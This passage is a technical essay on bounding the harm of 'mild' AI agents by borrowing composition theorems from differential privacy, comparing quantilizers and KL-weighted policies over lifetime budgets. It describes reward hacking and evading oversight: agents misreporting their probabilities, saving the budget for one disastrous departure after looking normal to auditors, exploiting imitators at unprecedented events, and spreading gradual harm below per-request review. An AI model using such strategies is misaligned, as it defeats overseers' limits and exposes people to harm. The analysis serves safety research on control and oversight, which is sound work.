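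Another privacy rule carries over as well. Rogers and colleagues state that nobody can weaken the guarantee by doing further calculations on a published output, provided they don't go back to the data. The counterpart of those calculations is the way the world responds to the agent, so a cap on the log-ratio of the agent's choices also covers the blackout that follows. (The rule doesn't cover a developer's choice among finished runs.)

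### Basic and advanced composition

Under *basic composition*, privacy losses add up. If each of k procedures satisfies ε-differential privacy, all of them together satisfy kε-differential privacy, even if an analyst chooses each one after seeing the earlier results. An agent capped at 0.1 nats per episode is therefore capped at 100 nats over 1,000 episodes.

*Advanced composition*, which dates from 2010, gives a lower total in exchange for a small allowance δ. In the form that Rogers and colleagues quote, the total is

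kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)).

With ε = 0.1, k = 1,000 and δ = 10^−6, the first term is 10.5 and the second is 16.6, so the total is about 27 nats instead of 100. In terms of harm, for any event that depends on the whole history,

probability under the agent ≤ e^total × probability under the base policy + δ.

The unrounded total of 27.1 nats gives a multiple of about 600 billion, which is enormous but far smaller than the multiple of about 3 × 10^43 that 100 nats gives.

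The saving requires many episodes, each with a small ε. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^−6, basic composition gives the lower total until the 35th episode. At ε = 2.30, the cap of a 0.1-quantilizer, the first term alone is nine times the basic total, so the formula gives no saving. Both theorems also assume that the number of episodes and the caps are fixed in advance. Choosing them based on earlier results requires other rules.

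### Why the losses partly cancel

*Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (Dong, Durfee and Rogers, 2019) explains composition as a random walk. The walk starts at zero, and in the worst case that ε-differential privacy allows, each procedure moves it up or down by ε. An upward step is slightly more likely, with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1).

A mild agent can produce the same walk. Suppose that in each episode the options fall into two groups, and the base policy picks from the higher-scoring group 47.5% of the time. The agent picks from it 52.5% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Each choice from the higher-scoring group then adds ln(0.525/0.475), or 0.1 nats, and each choice from the other group subtracts 0.1 nats.

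The agent's average log-ratio is 0.005 nats per episode, a twentieth of the maximum, so the average total after 1,000 episodes is 5 nats. The total reaches 100 nats only if the agent picks from the better group in all 1,000 episodes, which has a probability of about 10^-280.

We also need to know how far the total might rise above its expected value. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds this for a sum of k steps when each step lies in a range of width w, regardless of the earlier steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sum exceeds its expected value by no more than w√(k ln(1/δ)/2). The agent's steps run from −0.1 to 0.1, so w is 0.2 and the bound on the excess is 16.6 nats.

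Adding the average of 5 gives 21.6 nats. This agrees with the tighter form of advanced composition quoted in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2023). The older formula gives 27 because it uses a rougher estimate of the average. To exceed 21.6 nats, the agent would have to pick from the better group at least 609 times, compared with about 525 normally.

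The harm bound follows from splitting the histories that contain a harmful event into two sets. Those with a log-ratio of up to 21.6 are at most e^21.6 times as likely under the agent as under the base policy. The rest have a total probability of at most δ under the agent.

### Why a quantilizer gets no saving

A quantilizer with a cap of 0.1 nats has q = e^−0.1, or about 0.905. It drops the worst 9.5% of what the base policy might do and makes everything else 1.105 times as likely. Leaving aside an option that straddles the cut-off, the log-ratio is 0.1 whatever it picks, so the total after 1,000 episodes is exactly 100 nats in every possible lifetime. No tighter theorem can reduce this, because the basic total isn't an overestimate.

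A short proof by Rogers and Steinke (2021), in *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism*, helps to explain the difference. Let L be the log-ratio of the action an agent takes, and suppose L always lies in a range of width w. Hoeffding's lemma, a general fact about quantities with a limited range, then gives

average of L ≤ w²/8 − ln(average of e^−L).

Here e^−L is the base policy's probability of the action divided by the agent's. When we average this ratio over the agent's own choices, the agent's probabilities cancel. The average is therefore the base policy's total probability for all the actions the agent might take, which we call s.

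Both datasets in a privacy comparison must allow the same outputs, so s is 1 and the logarithm is zero. Otherwise, an observer who saw an output possible on only one of the datasets would know which one was real. For a quantilizer, w is zero and s is 0.905, so the bound on its average log-ratio comes entirely from the options it has dropped and equals −ln 0.905, or 0.1 nats.

We can combine the two steps into a single bound for mild agents. If w and s hold in every episode, whatever happened earlier, then except with probability δ,

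lifetime log-ratio ≤ k × [w²/8 + ln(1/s)] + w√(k ln(1/δ)/2).

This is derived from the privacy results and is not a published theorem about mild agents. The formula gives a lower total than basic composition if the agent keeps every option open and never changes any probability by much. Low average divergence isn't enough, because a single large change can still make w large. In the earlier example of a rare disaster that becomes 10,000 times likelier, the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, but w is over 9, and the formula gives a higher total than basic composition.

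### Agents that reweight instead of dropping

An *exponentially weighted policy* keeps every option open. It makes each action's probability proportional to

B(a) × exp(β × r(a)),

where B(a) is the base policy's probability, r(a) is a reward between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of optimization. With β = 0.1, the agent multiplies the weight of a top-scoring action by 1.105 and leaves the weight of an action with zero reward unchanged. It then rescales all the weights so that they add up to one.

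This is the same agent that Marklund and colleagues describe, the one that maximizes λ times its expected score minus its KL divergence from the base policy. To see why, let Z be the sum of all the weights before rescaling, and take β = λ. For any agent A,

λ × expected score − KL(A ‖ base policy) = ln Z − KL(A ‖ exponentially weighted policy).

The last term is never negative and is zero only if A is the exponentially weighted policy, so the best choice is to reweight the base policy in this way.

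The agent's log-ratio for an action is β × r(a) − ln Z. Since r(a) lies between 0 and 1, the log-ratio lies in a range of width β. No options are missing, so s is 1. The combined bound becomes

kβ²/8 + β√(k ln(1/δ)/2).

For β = 0.1, the average is at most 0.00125 nats per episode. Over 1,000 episodes with δ = 10^−6, the two terms are 1.25 and 8.3, which add up to about 9.6 nats. The agent's probability of causing any given kind of disaster is then at most about 14,000 times the base policy's, plus δ.

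We can check this against the paper by Dong and colleagues, which is about the *exponential mechanism*, a standard way to choose from a list of options while protecting the records used to make the choice. The mechanism scores each option from those records and picks one with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled score. Changing one record changes the scores. If we include the logarithm of B(a) in each action's score, the agent and its base policy are the same mechanism with different scores, because only the agent's scores include the reward.

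Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition*, introduced the idea of measuring the width of the range, and their composition rule would give 13.3 nats for the example. Dong and colleagues later found a better bound on the average. In place of β²/8 they have

β/(1 − e^−β) − 1 − ln[β/(1 − e^−β)],

which is 0.0012498 for β = 0.1, compared with 0.00125. Their second term is identical to the one derived here, so both methods give a lifetime total of 9.56 nats.

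Dong and colleagues also show that an adversary who chooses each mechanism after seeing the earlier results can usually cause more privacy loss than any plan fixed in advance. In their random walk, larger upward steps are less likely. The adversary can try for them when the total is low and take smaller, more likely steps when it is high. They suspect that the difference is small, but they haven't proved it.

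An agent whose rewards depend on earlier episodes is in the same position as that adversary, so the bound of 9.6 nats still covers it. Dong and colleagues also give an exact formula for plans fixed in advance, but a designer shouldn't use it for an agent that adapts.

Even with the saving, the lifetime total grows without limit. After about 44,000 episodes at β = 0.1, the average term exceeds the allowance for fluctuations, and from then on the total grows almost in proportion to the number of episodes. After a million episodes the bound is about 1,500 nats, which is far below the basic total of 100,000 but much too high to limit harm.

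The bound also requires rewards to stay within their assumed limits. If the agent finds a way to score 100 when the maximum should be 1, that score multiplies the action's weight by e^10, or about 22,000. A designer can prevent this by capping every reward at 1 before the agent uses it. A neural network trained with a KL penalty will only approximate the formula, and a low average divergence in tests doesn't establish the range of its log-ratios.

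Not every penalty for unusual behaviour leads to an exponentially weighted policy. *When to use quantilization* points out that an agent that maximizes a mixture of its score and the logarithm of the base policy's probability tends to settle on one action. The KL penalty avoids this because it also includes the agent's own probabilities, which rewards the agent for spreading its choices across several actions.

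### Comparing agents of equal strength

The drop from 100 nats to 9.6 exaggerates the advantage of reweighting, because the two agents don't optimize equally hard. Suppose that under the base policy, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. We can then compare average scores as well as lifetime totals over 1,000 episodes, again with δ = 10^−6:

| Agent | Average score | Bound on lifetime total, in nats |
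|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.500 | 0 |
| Quantilizer that drops the worst 9.5% | 0.548 | 100 |
| Exponentially weighted, β = 0.1 | 0.508 | 9.6 |
| Quantilizer that drops the worst 0.95% | 0.505 | 9.6 |
| Exponentially weighted, β = 0.574 | 0.548 | 89 |

With the same lifetime total of 9.6 nats, the exponentially weighted agent improves on the base policy's score by 0.0083 per episode, about 1.7 times the quantilizer's improvement of 0.0048.

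If we hold the average score at 0.548 instead, reweighting reduces the total only from 100 nats to 89. But the bound of 89 has to hold for even the least favourable spread of scores. If the scores are evenly spread, the total over 1,000 episodes averages 13.6 nats with a standard deviation of 5.2, so by the normal approximation it exceeds about 38 nats only once in a million lifetimes. A designer who knew how the scores were spread could therefore count much less against the budget.

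The quantilizer is still better within a single episode, because no agent with the same cap on maximum divergence scores higher on one decision. To reach an average score of 0.548, the exponentially weighted agent has to make the best options up to 1.31 times as likely as under the base policy, while the quantilizer makes them 1.105 times as likely. The quantilizer therefore has the stronger guarantee when the main danger is one bad episode, but the exponentially weighted agent has the stronger one when the danger is a pattern across hundreds of episodes.

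### How small δ must be

The allowance δ adds directly to the bound on the probability of a disaster. Suppose the electricity company will accept a blackout in at most one agent lifetime in 100,000. If it sets δ at one in 1,000, the theorem can't rule out a blackout in one lifetime in 1,000, even if the base policy never causes one. So δ has to be well below the blackout probability the company will accept.

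With δ = 10^−6, the allowance takes up a tenth of the company's tolerance. The base policy's blackout probability, multiplied by 14,000, has to fit within the rest, so the base policy must cause a blackout in fewer than about one lifetime in 1.6 billion.

Fortunately, a smaller δ doesn't raise the total by much, because the formula contains only the square root of its logarithm. For the agent with β = 0.1 over 1,000 episodes:

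| δ | Lifetime total, in nats | Multiple of the base policy's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 7.1 | about 1,200 |
| 10^−6 | 9.6 | about 14,000 |
| 10^−9 | 11.4 | about 92,000 |
| 10^−12 | 13.0 | about 440,000 |

If the episodes are alike, the excluded lifetimes are the ones where a blackout is most likely. The exponentially weighted agent's log-ratio rises with its reward, so the lifetimes whose log-ratio exceeds 9.6 nats are those in which it collected unusually high reward. On the grid, loose thresholds are a source of high reward, and they also make blackouts more likely.

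A bound on expected loss must include δ multiplied by the largest possible harm. If that harm is a blackout costing $10 billion, a δ of 10^−6 adds $10,000 to the bound. If the harm has no upper limit, any δ above zero leaves the expected loss without a bound, although the bound on the probability still holds.

A second reason for using δ is that some outputs are possible on only one of the two datasets. Durfee and Rogers wanted to publish lists such as the ten most popular articles without knowing in advance which articles existed. If only one person had read an article, it couldn't appear in the list without that person's data, so the privacy loss from listing it would be infinite. Their algorithm compares noisy counts with a noisy threshold, which makes such an output very unlikely, and δ covers the remaining probability. Whitehouse and colleagues likewise allow for rare "catastrophic"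 failures in which the privacy loss is infinite.

The counterpart is an agent that occasionally does something its base policy would never do. The allowed probability of such actions adds up across episodes, so one in a million per episode becomes one in 1,000 over 1,000 episodes. Keeping the lifetime total at one in a million would require a limit of one in a billion per episode, and a developer would need billions of test episodes to check this by sampling. An exact quantilizer or exponentially weighted policy avoids the problem because it never takes an action that its base policy excludes.

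### Where the analogy with privacy fails

Durfee and Rogers work in the *trusted curator* model, where someone trustworthy holds all the records and runs the private procedures. The analyst may be hostile but can only ask questions, and the curator adds the noise. A mild agent may have to do the curator's job as well as its own, both choosing its probabilities and drawing the action from them. An untrustworthy agent could report the right probabilities and then choose its action some other way.

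Cheating of this kind can be very hard to detect. If an agent is supposed to pick from the better group 52.5% of the time, the number of such picks over 1,000 requests varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 16. An auditor who counted the agent's choices would therefore probably not notice if it deliberately loosened all ten thresholds and behaved properly in the other 990 requests.

Privacy researchers can avoid relying on a curator by using the *local* model, in which each record is randomized before anyone collects it. The nearest equivalent here is to move the random draw outside the agent. The agent would score the options, and a separate program the designer trusts would apply the weights and pick one. The designer would also have to make sure that the agent couldn't act in any other way.

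A second difference is that we can interpret a total privacy loss, which limits how much an observer can learn, without knowing how common any outcome is. With a loss of 9.6 nats, a neighbour who thought there was a 1% chance that Taro disliked potatoes could become more than 99% sure, which is very poor protection. For an agent, whether 9.6 nats is acceptable depends on how often the base policy causes a blackout. It might be acceptable if that happens in one lifetime in ten billion, but if it happens in one in 10,000, the bound on the agent's probability of causing a blackout is above 1 and gives no protection.

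Physical harm can also continue after the spending stops. A database that has used up its budget gives no more answers, but a threshold that the agent has already loosened stays loose after the agent shuts down. On the other hand, all the queries to one database draw on the same records, while some of an agent's episodes may have nothing to do with one another. (Privacy has a separate rule for analyses of separate records.)

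The third difference is that a mildness guarantee depends on one particular base policy, which can be wrong. The guarantee carries over any mistakes in that policy, whereas differential privacy holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, whether or not the data are accurate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises this problem for quantilizers, asking where trusted distributions come from and how anyone could estimate their expected error. It also warns that performance may improve steadily as a designer relaxes the limit, until a failure that could be sudden. The same could happen to a designer who keeps raising β because the scores look good.

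Errors in the base policy accumulate too. Suppose careful engineers would choose a loose threshold 5% of the time, but the model trained to imitate them does so 10% of the time. Relative to the real engineers, each loose threshold then adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, that the lifetime total leaves out. Ten loose thresholds add 6.9 nats, which makes the imitation 1,024 times as likely as the engineers to cause the blackout before the agent optimizes anything. Because the model makes the same mistake every time, these errors don't cancel as random fluctuations do.

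## What an agent can do inside a fixed total

A designer can add up a lifetime total correctly and still allow serious harm. The total measures the agent's distance from a base policy, which is often only an imitation of the people the designer trusts. An agent that optimizes can look for the situations where the imitation is most mistaken and cause harm there.

Cohen and colleagues study this in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, which puts a KL limit on an agent's whole life. An agent and the humans it should resemble can both have a small KL divergence from an imitation of those humans, while the agent's divergence from the humans themselves is large. Suppose the engineers never switch off a certain alarm, but their imitation switches it off in one request out of 100. The engineers' divergence from the imitation is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. Training an imitator makes this figure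 small, so the developer would be satisfied. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the engineers, because it sometimes does something they never do.

### Why an imitator can't rule out simple behaviour

The base policy in the paper's main theorem is an idealized imitator. It gives every computer program that could predict people's actions a starting weight, which halves with each extra bit of program length. As it observes more actions, it shifts weight towards the programs that predict best. This is Solomonoff induction, which no real computer could carry out.

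Trusted people choose the actions for a while, and then the agent takes over. Now consider an *unprecedented event*, something that has not happened before, such as the first request to arrive during a solar eclipse. The argument has four steps:

1. Any program that predicts the engineers has a twin. The twin makes the same predictions until the event, and after that it predicts actions that score almost as high as possible on the agent's goal.
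2. The twin is longer by at most Δ bits, which is the code for recognizing the event, stating the goal and a target score, and searching for good actions. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
3. Until the event, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of evidence about the engineers can move weight from one to the other.
4. When the event happens, the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that a near-optimal agent gives it.

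So an agent can copy the imitator until the event, adding no KL divergence, then pursue its goal almost perfectly for the rest of its life. Its total KL divergence from the imitator is at most Δ bits, or 0.69 × Δ nats, however long that life is. The theorem as printed has a figure about twice as high, but the proof gives this one. Step 4 holds for every sequence, not only on average, so the same bound applies to the maximum divergence, and capping that instead of KL would not remove the problem.

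The cost stops growing because the imitator also learns from what the agent does. Here is an invented case. When the eclipse begins, the imitator puts 99.9% of its weight on the idea that engineers loosen a threshold in 1% of requests, and 0.1% on the idea that from then on they always do. The agent loosens one every time:

| Request | Imitator's probability of loosening | Cost, in nats | Total so far |
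|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 4.51 | 4.51 |
| 2 | 10% | 2.30 | 6.81 |
| 3 | 91% | 0.09 | 6.91 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 6.91 |

The total can never exceed ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats. If the base policy had loosened thresholds 1% of the time regardless of what had happened before, each loosening would have added 4.61 nats, and 100 of them would have added 461 nats.

Watching the engineers for longer hardly helps. It uses up the simple events, so the next unprecedented one takes a longer description, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the description's length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses time steps as events, such as step 10^100, which is easy to describe but which an agent might never reach. An agent that can't wait could use the current step as its event, and specifying one of the first million steps takes only a little over 20 bits,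 or about 14 nats.

How the theorem applies to a particular budget depends on Δ. A budget of 10 nats is only 14.4 bits, and nobody could write a planning program that short in an ordinary programming language, so the theorem doesn't show that a 10-nat limit would fail against this imitator. But it does show that a designer can't safely relax the limit much as the imitation improves. Cohen and colleagues worry about an agent that can get near-maximal reward only by taking control of its own reward, since a simple program can describe that goal.

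### A teacher that learned to say nothing

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, a smaller model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. An episode lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words). Mixtral was also the teacher's base policy, and the agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode.

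They first tried a fixed penalty per token, as is usual in industry. Either the agent ignored the penalty once it had found a high-reward strategy, or the penalty was so high that the agent never learned anything. So they built the budget into the agent. After each token, they subtracted that token's log-ratio from the remaining budget, and the network chose what fraction of the remainder to use on the next token.

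The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty message tends to get an empty reply, which the rating model scores as neutral, or 0.5. Agents with 20 nats used much of their budget early to establish mutual silence. After that, Mixtral itself gave further silence a high probability, so continuing it used almost none of the remaining budget. These agents also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode and also used budget roughly only once. Agents with 10 nats didn't have enough budget to change the spacing, and they kept up the silence less reliably.

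The researchers had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of transcripts, and it chose the base model's over the 10-nat agents' in 84.7% of comparisons and over the 20-nat agents' in 88.7%. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is trying to talk. If so, the agents were further from real teachers than from Mixtral's imitation of them.

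Longer conversations didn't weaken the effect. The researchers retrained agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total allowances, which halved the average per token. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think about total divergence rather than divergence per token.

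The experiment was small, with three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10. The researchers discarded one of the four because its agent had learned to get much less reward than the others. The behaviour observed, a teacher staying silent, is also rude but not dangerous. The experiment supports the idea that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour using few nats, but it doesn't test the claim that near-optimal behaviour is usually simple. In the version published at a 2025 conference, Cohen and colleagues cautiously describe the formal results as "plausibly relevant in practice".

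### Saving the allowance for one large departure

A lifetime budget doesn't require an agent to use it evenly. Suppose an electricity company gives its agent 10 nats for 1,000 requests. An even split would allow 0.01 nats per request, making any action at most 1% likelier than under the base policy. But the agent can instead follow the base policy exactly for 999 requests, so that an auditor finds nothing unusual, and use all 10 nats on the last one. If the base policy takes some disastrous action once in 22,000 requests, the agent can then take it with near certainty. A separate cap on each episode would prevent a jump of this size.

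If the budget limits only KL divergence, the agent can also gamble on much rarer outcomes, as in the earlier example of the rare disaster. With a budget of 10 nats, the highest probabilities it can reach are:

| How often the base policy causes the outcome | Under a cap on maximum divergence | Under a cap on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million lifetimes | 2.2% | 76% |
| 1 in 10 billion (the ten-sensor blackout) | 0.0002% | 46% |
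| 1 in 10^30 | about 2 in 10^26 | 15% |

A 10-nat cap on maximum divergence would therefore protect well against the blackout, if the figure for the base policy is right. But the same cap on KL divergence would allow a blackout in nearly half of all lifetimes.

Some measures are even worse than KL divergence. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. If a designer caps it at 1%, the agent can do something the base policy never does in up to 1% of lifetimes, which a KL limit would at least rule out. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation cap, only actions that are optimal for the agent's goal become more likely, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

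A KL limit, like the quantilizer's guarantee, depends on the base policy's own risk. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows this for systems whose reward comes from an imperfect automatic checker.

### Rare results with enormous rewards

An agent gains most from gambling within a KL limit when a few rare results have enormous rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards with a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

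For example, suppose that under the base policy the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, for any t from 1 upwards. The average reward is then 1.5. An agent picks some large t and collects a reward above it with probability 10/t, but otherwise behaves like the base policy:

| t | Probability under the base policy | Probability under the agent | Agent's average reward | KL divergence, in nats |
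|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 16.4 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 100,000 | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

The average reward stays about eleven times the base policy's, while the divergence falls towards zero. Replacing the 10 with a larger number gives an average as high as we like. This would still work if the limit covered the agent's whole life, because Kwa and colleagues prove the result for the divergence of complete histories.

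If the huge rewards come from errors in the written goal, collecting them has no real value. In the last row, the agent behaves like the base policy in all but one in 100,000 lifetimes, so it is about as useful as the base policy despite its high score. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

A cap on maximum divergence prevents this. A 0.1-quantilizer can raise the average reward to at most 15, ten times the base policy's average, whatever the shape of the tail. In this example it reaches only 3.2.

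KL limits work better when the tail is light. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL cap then also caps the average reward. If the errors are also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, an agent can achieve as much true value as we like under a weak enough KL penalty.

To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. An agent that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would use 13.35 nats and raise its average reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and the errors probably aren't independent of the true value.

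Other rewards may well be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, since financial returns have heavy tails. Capping each reward would remove the problem, but the agent would then have no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose limiting a Rényi divergence between KL and maximum divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily than KL does. The best policy under such a limit usually drops every option below some reward threshold and favours the rest in proportion to a power of how far their reward exceeds it, whereas a KL limit gives exponential weights. They prove that this caps the average reward for many heavy tails, though the proof doesn't cover tails as heavy as 1/t³. They also show that the average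 reward under best-of-n selection grows only as a power of ln n, which avoids the worst of the problem.

In experiments, Rényi limits kept the reward the agent optimized more in line with a "gold" reward, which stood for what people wanted. Some of the rewards were deliberately made heavy-tailed, because common open reward models look roughly light-tailed. Capping the written reward does not by itself cap hidden harm.

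*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that a tight limit keeps the agent mediocre if the reference policy is mediocre, while a loose one lets the agent exploit errors in the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage without repairing the reward. It also cites recent large training runs that dropped the KL penalty, in one case because the developers thought large departures from the reference policy could improve reasoning. Those developers would probably resist a lifetime budget.

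### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its models of the person it imitates. The cautious one keeps every model that is still reasonably likely and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person to choose.

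Here is an invented example with two equally likely models of an engineer:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Ordinary imitator | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the threshold alone | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Tighten it | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Loosen it | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask the engineer | – | – | – | 0.20 |

An agent whose base policy is the ordinary imitator could make certain that it loosens the threshold by using ln 20, or 3.0 nats, of its budget. No finite budget would let it loosen the threshold without asking if its base policy were the cautious imitator.

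If the true model of the engineer is among the models the imitator keeps, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the engineer does. An agent's log-ratio against the imitator is then at least as high as against the engineer. So an agent that stays within a budget measured from the imitator also stays within that budget measured from the engineer, which the ordinary imitator couldn't guarantee.

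The imitator keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and every model with a higher weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator keeps the true model for the agent's whole life if α is below δ times that model's starting weight. With a starting weight of one in a million and δ = 1%, α has to be below one in 100 million. The designer has to estimate the starting weight, and the true model must be among the candidates.

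Earlier theory on imitation assumed an environment that restarts, as when a driving agent gets a new car after every crash. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's results don't need that assumption. Their imitator also updates its weights only on actions that a person chose. In the eclipse example, such an imitator would never have learned to expect loose thresholds from the agent's own behaviour, and each one would have used 4.51 nats of the total.

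The main drawback is that requests for help take up the engineer's time. The proof shows that if we cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the cubes, the expected total over an infinite lifetime is finite. Requests therefore become rare, but they may never stop. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t satisfies the condition and leads to about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million.

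Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated an imitator standing in for a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator considered about half a million possible models of her. Over 32,768 steps it asked her about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left in any of 20 runs. But the clients' tastes never changed, and the true model of the agent was always one of the candidates.

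Nobody yet knows how to build a good approximation for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards one. They are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far an agent surpasses people.

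Readers on LessWrong objected to that last limit. In reply to Cohen and colleagues, one wrote that the plan works only until someone wants an AI system to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another argued that people can judge results well beyond what they could achieve, and might happily reward a cure for malaria even if it involved some steps they would never take.

A further reply suggested checking divergence at several scales, so that a conversation has to look normal both token by token and in summary. The silent teacher might fail the summary check. But a summary can't diverge from the base policy by more than the full text does, so a summary check with the same 10-nat limit would be redundant. A designer would need a tighter limit for summaries, perhaps 1 nat. The agent could then vary its wording freely, but it would be hard for it to change what kind of conversation it was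 having. The reader noted that someone would have to test whether undesirable conversations have less probable summaries.

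## Dividing the budget and deciding when to stop

A lifetime budget needs a rule that sets how far the agent may depart from its base policy in each episode and what happens when the budget runs out. For the same total budget, the choice of rule can determine whether the agent is useful or hardly differs from its base policy.

### What a lifetime cap costs

Suppose the electricity company wants no history to be more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base policy, which gives a lifetime budget of 4.6 nats. If the agent is a quantilizer with the same q in every episode, its values of q must multiply to 1/100. Over ten episodes, each q is 0.01^(1/10), or 0.63, so the agent may choose from the top 63% of what the base policy might do. Over 100 episodes, each q is 0.955, so the agent discards only the worst 4.5%.

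To see how much performance this costs, suppose that the base policy's score in each episode follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last three columns give the agent's expected improvement, added up over all its episodes:

| Episodes | Share kept in each episode | Separate quantilizers | One quantilizer for the whole lifetime | Best under a KL cap of 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
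| 1 | 1% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 63% | 6.0 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 95.5% | 9.9 | 26.7 | 30.3 |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 13.5 | 84.3 | 96.0 |

Without a lifetime cap, an agent that chose from the top 1% in each of 100 episodes would improve the total by about 267. With the cap, separate quantilizers would improve it by 9.9, which is 96% less.

Using a separate quantilizer for each episode works badly because each one uses up the same amount of budget whatever it picks, even when the result is ordinary. A quantilizer that ranks whole lifetimes and draws from the best 1% can optimize most episodes very little, as long as the total score is high. But this requires a rough estimate, in advance, of the scores available in later episodes.

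### Why spreading pays

Under a KL cap, the agent gets the highest average score by reweighting the base policy exponentially. If scores follow the bell curve above, multiplying the probability of each score x by e^(βx) and rescaling moves the whole curve up by β without changing its shape. The log-ratio for a score x is then βx − β²/2. The agent's average score is β, so its average log-ratio is β²/2. If the episode's allowance is k nats, then

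improvement in the mean = β = √(2k).

The improvement grows with the square root of the allowance, so a quarter of the allowance still gives half the improvement. If the agent uses 10 nats in one episode, it raises its expected score by 4.5 standard deviations. If it spreads them over 1,000 episodes, it has 0.01 nats per episode and gains only 0.14 standard deviations in each, but 141 in total.

A lifetime cap therefore suits work that consists of many small improvements to something the base policy already does fairly well. In each episode, the agent's average result would be at the base policy's 56th percentile. A customer would hardly notice this improvement on a single request but might well notice it over a year. The cap is poorly suited to research when the goal is one exceptional result. A score 4.5 standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 260,000 base-policy episodes,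 and aiming for one uses the entire budget.

The same arithmetic also benefits an agent that causes harm gradually. Suppose each maintenance request moves the grid's average shutdown threshold up or down by about one unit, and these changes average zero under the base policy. After 1,000 requests, the base policy's total change has a standard deviation of about 32 units. If the grid becomes unsafe once the threshold has risen by 100 units, the base policy ends above that level in about one lifetime in 1,300. An agent that spreads a 10-nat budget evenly across the requests, always favoring increases, raises the threshold by 141 units on average and ends above the unsafe level about 90% of the time.

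A reviewer who checked any single request would see a shift of 0.14 standard deviations, far too small to notice. The sum of all 1,000 changes would be 4.5 standard deviations too high, so an auditor needs to check totals as well as single requests. A lifetime cap does stop an agent from evading the limit by splitting up a job, though, because the total stays the same however the job is divided. With only a per-episode limit, splitting the job into ten episodes gives the agent ten allowances.

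### Equal, shrinking and task-based shares

Dividing the budget equally gives the best total if every episode is alike and the designer knows how many there will be. If there are more episodes than planned, the budget runs out before the last one, and if there are fewer, some of it goes unused.

For a life of unknown length, the shares have to shrink so that they never add up to more than the total. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … comes to π²/6, so an agent with a budget of B can have 6B/(π²t²) in episode t, however long it lasts. With 10 nats this gives 6.08 nats in the first episode and 1.52 in the second, and 94% of the budget is gone after ten episodes. A slower decline such as 1/t^1.1 also has a finite sum. Another option is to allow a fixed fraction of whatever remains. Here is how they compare, with improvements in standard deviations as before:

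| How 10 nats are divided | First share, in nats | Improvement over 10 episodes | Improvement over 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally over 1,000 episodes | 0.01 | 1.4 | 141 |
| In proportion to 1/t² | 6.08 | 10.2 | 26 |
| In proportion to 1/t^1.1 | 0.94 | 6.5 | 66 |
| 1% of what remains each time | 0.10 | 4.4 | 89 |

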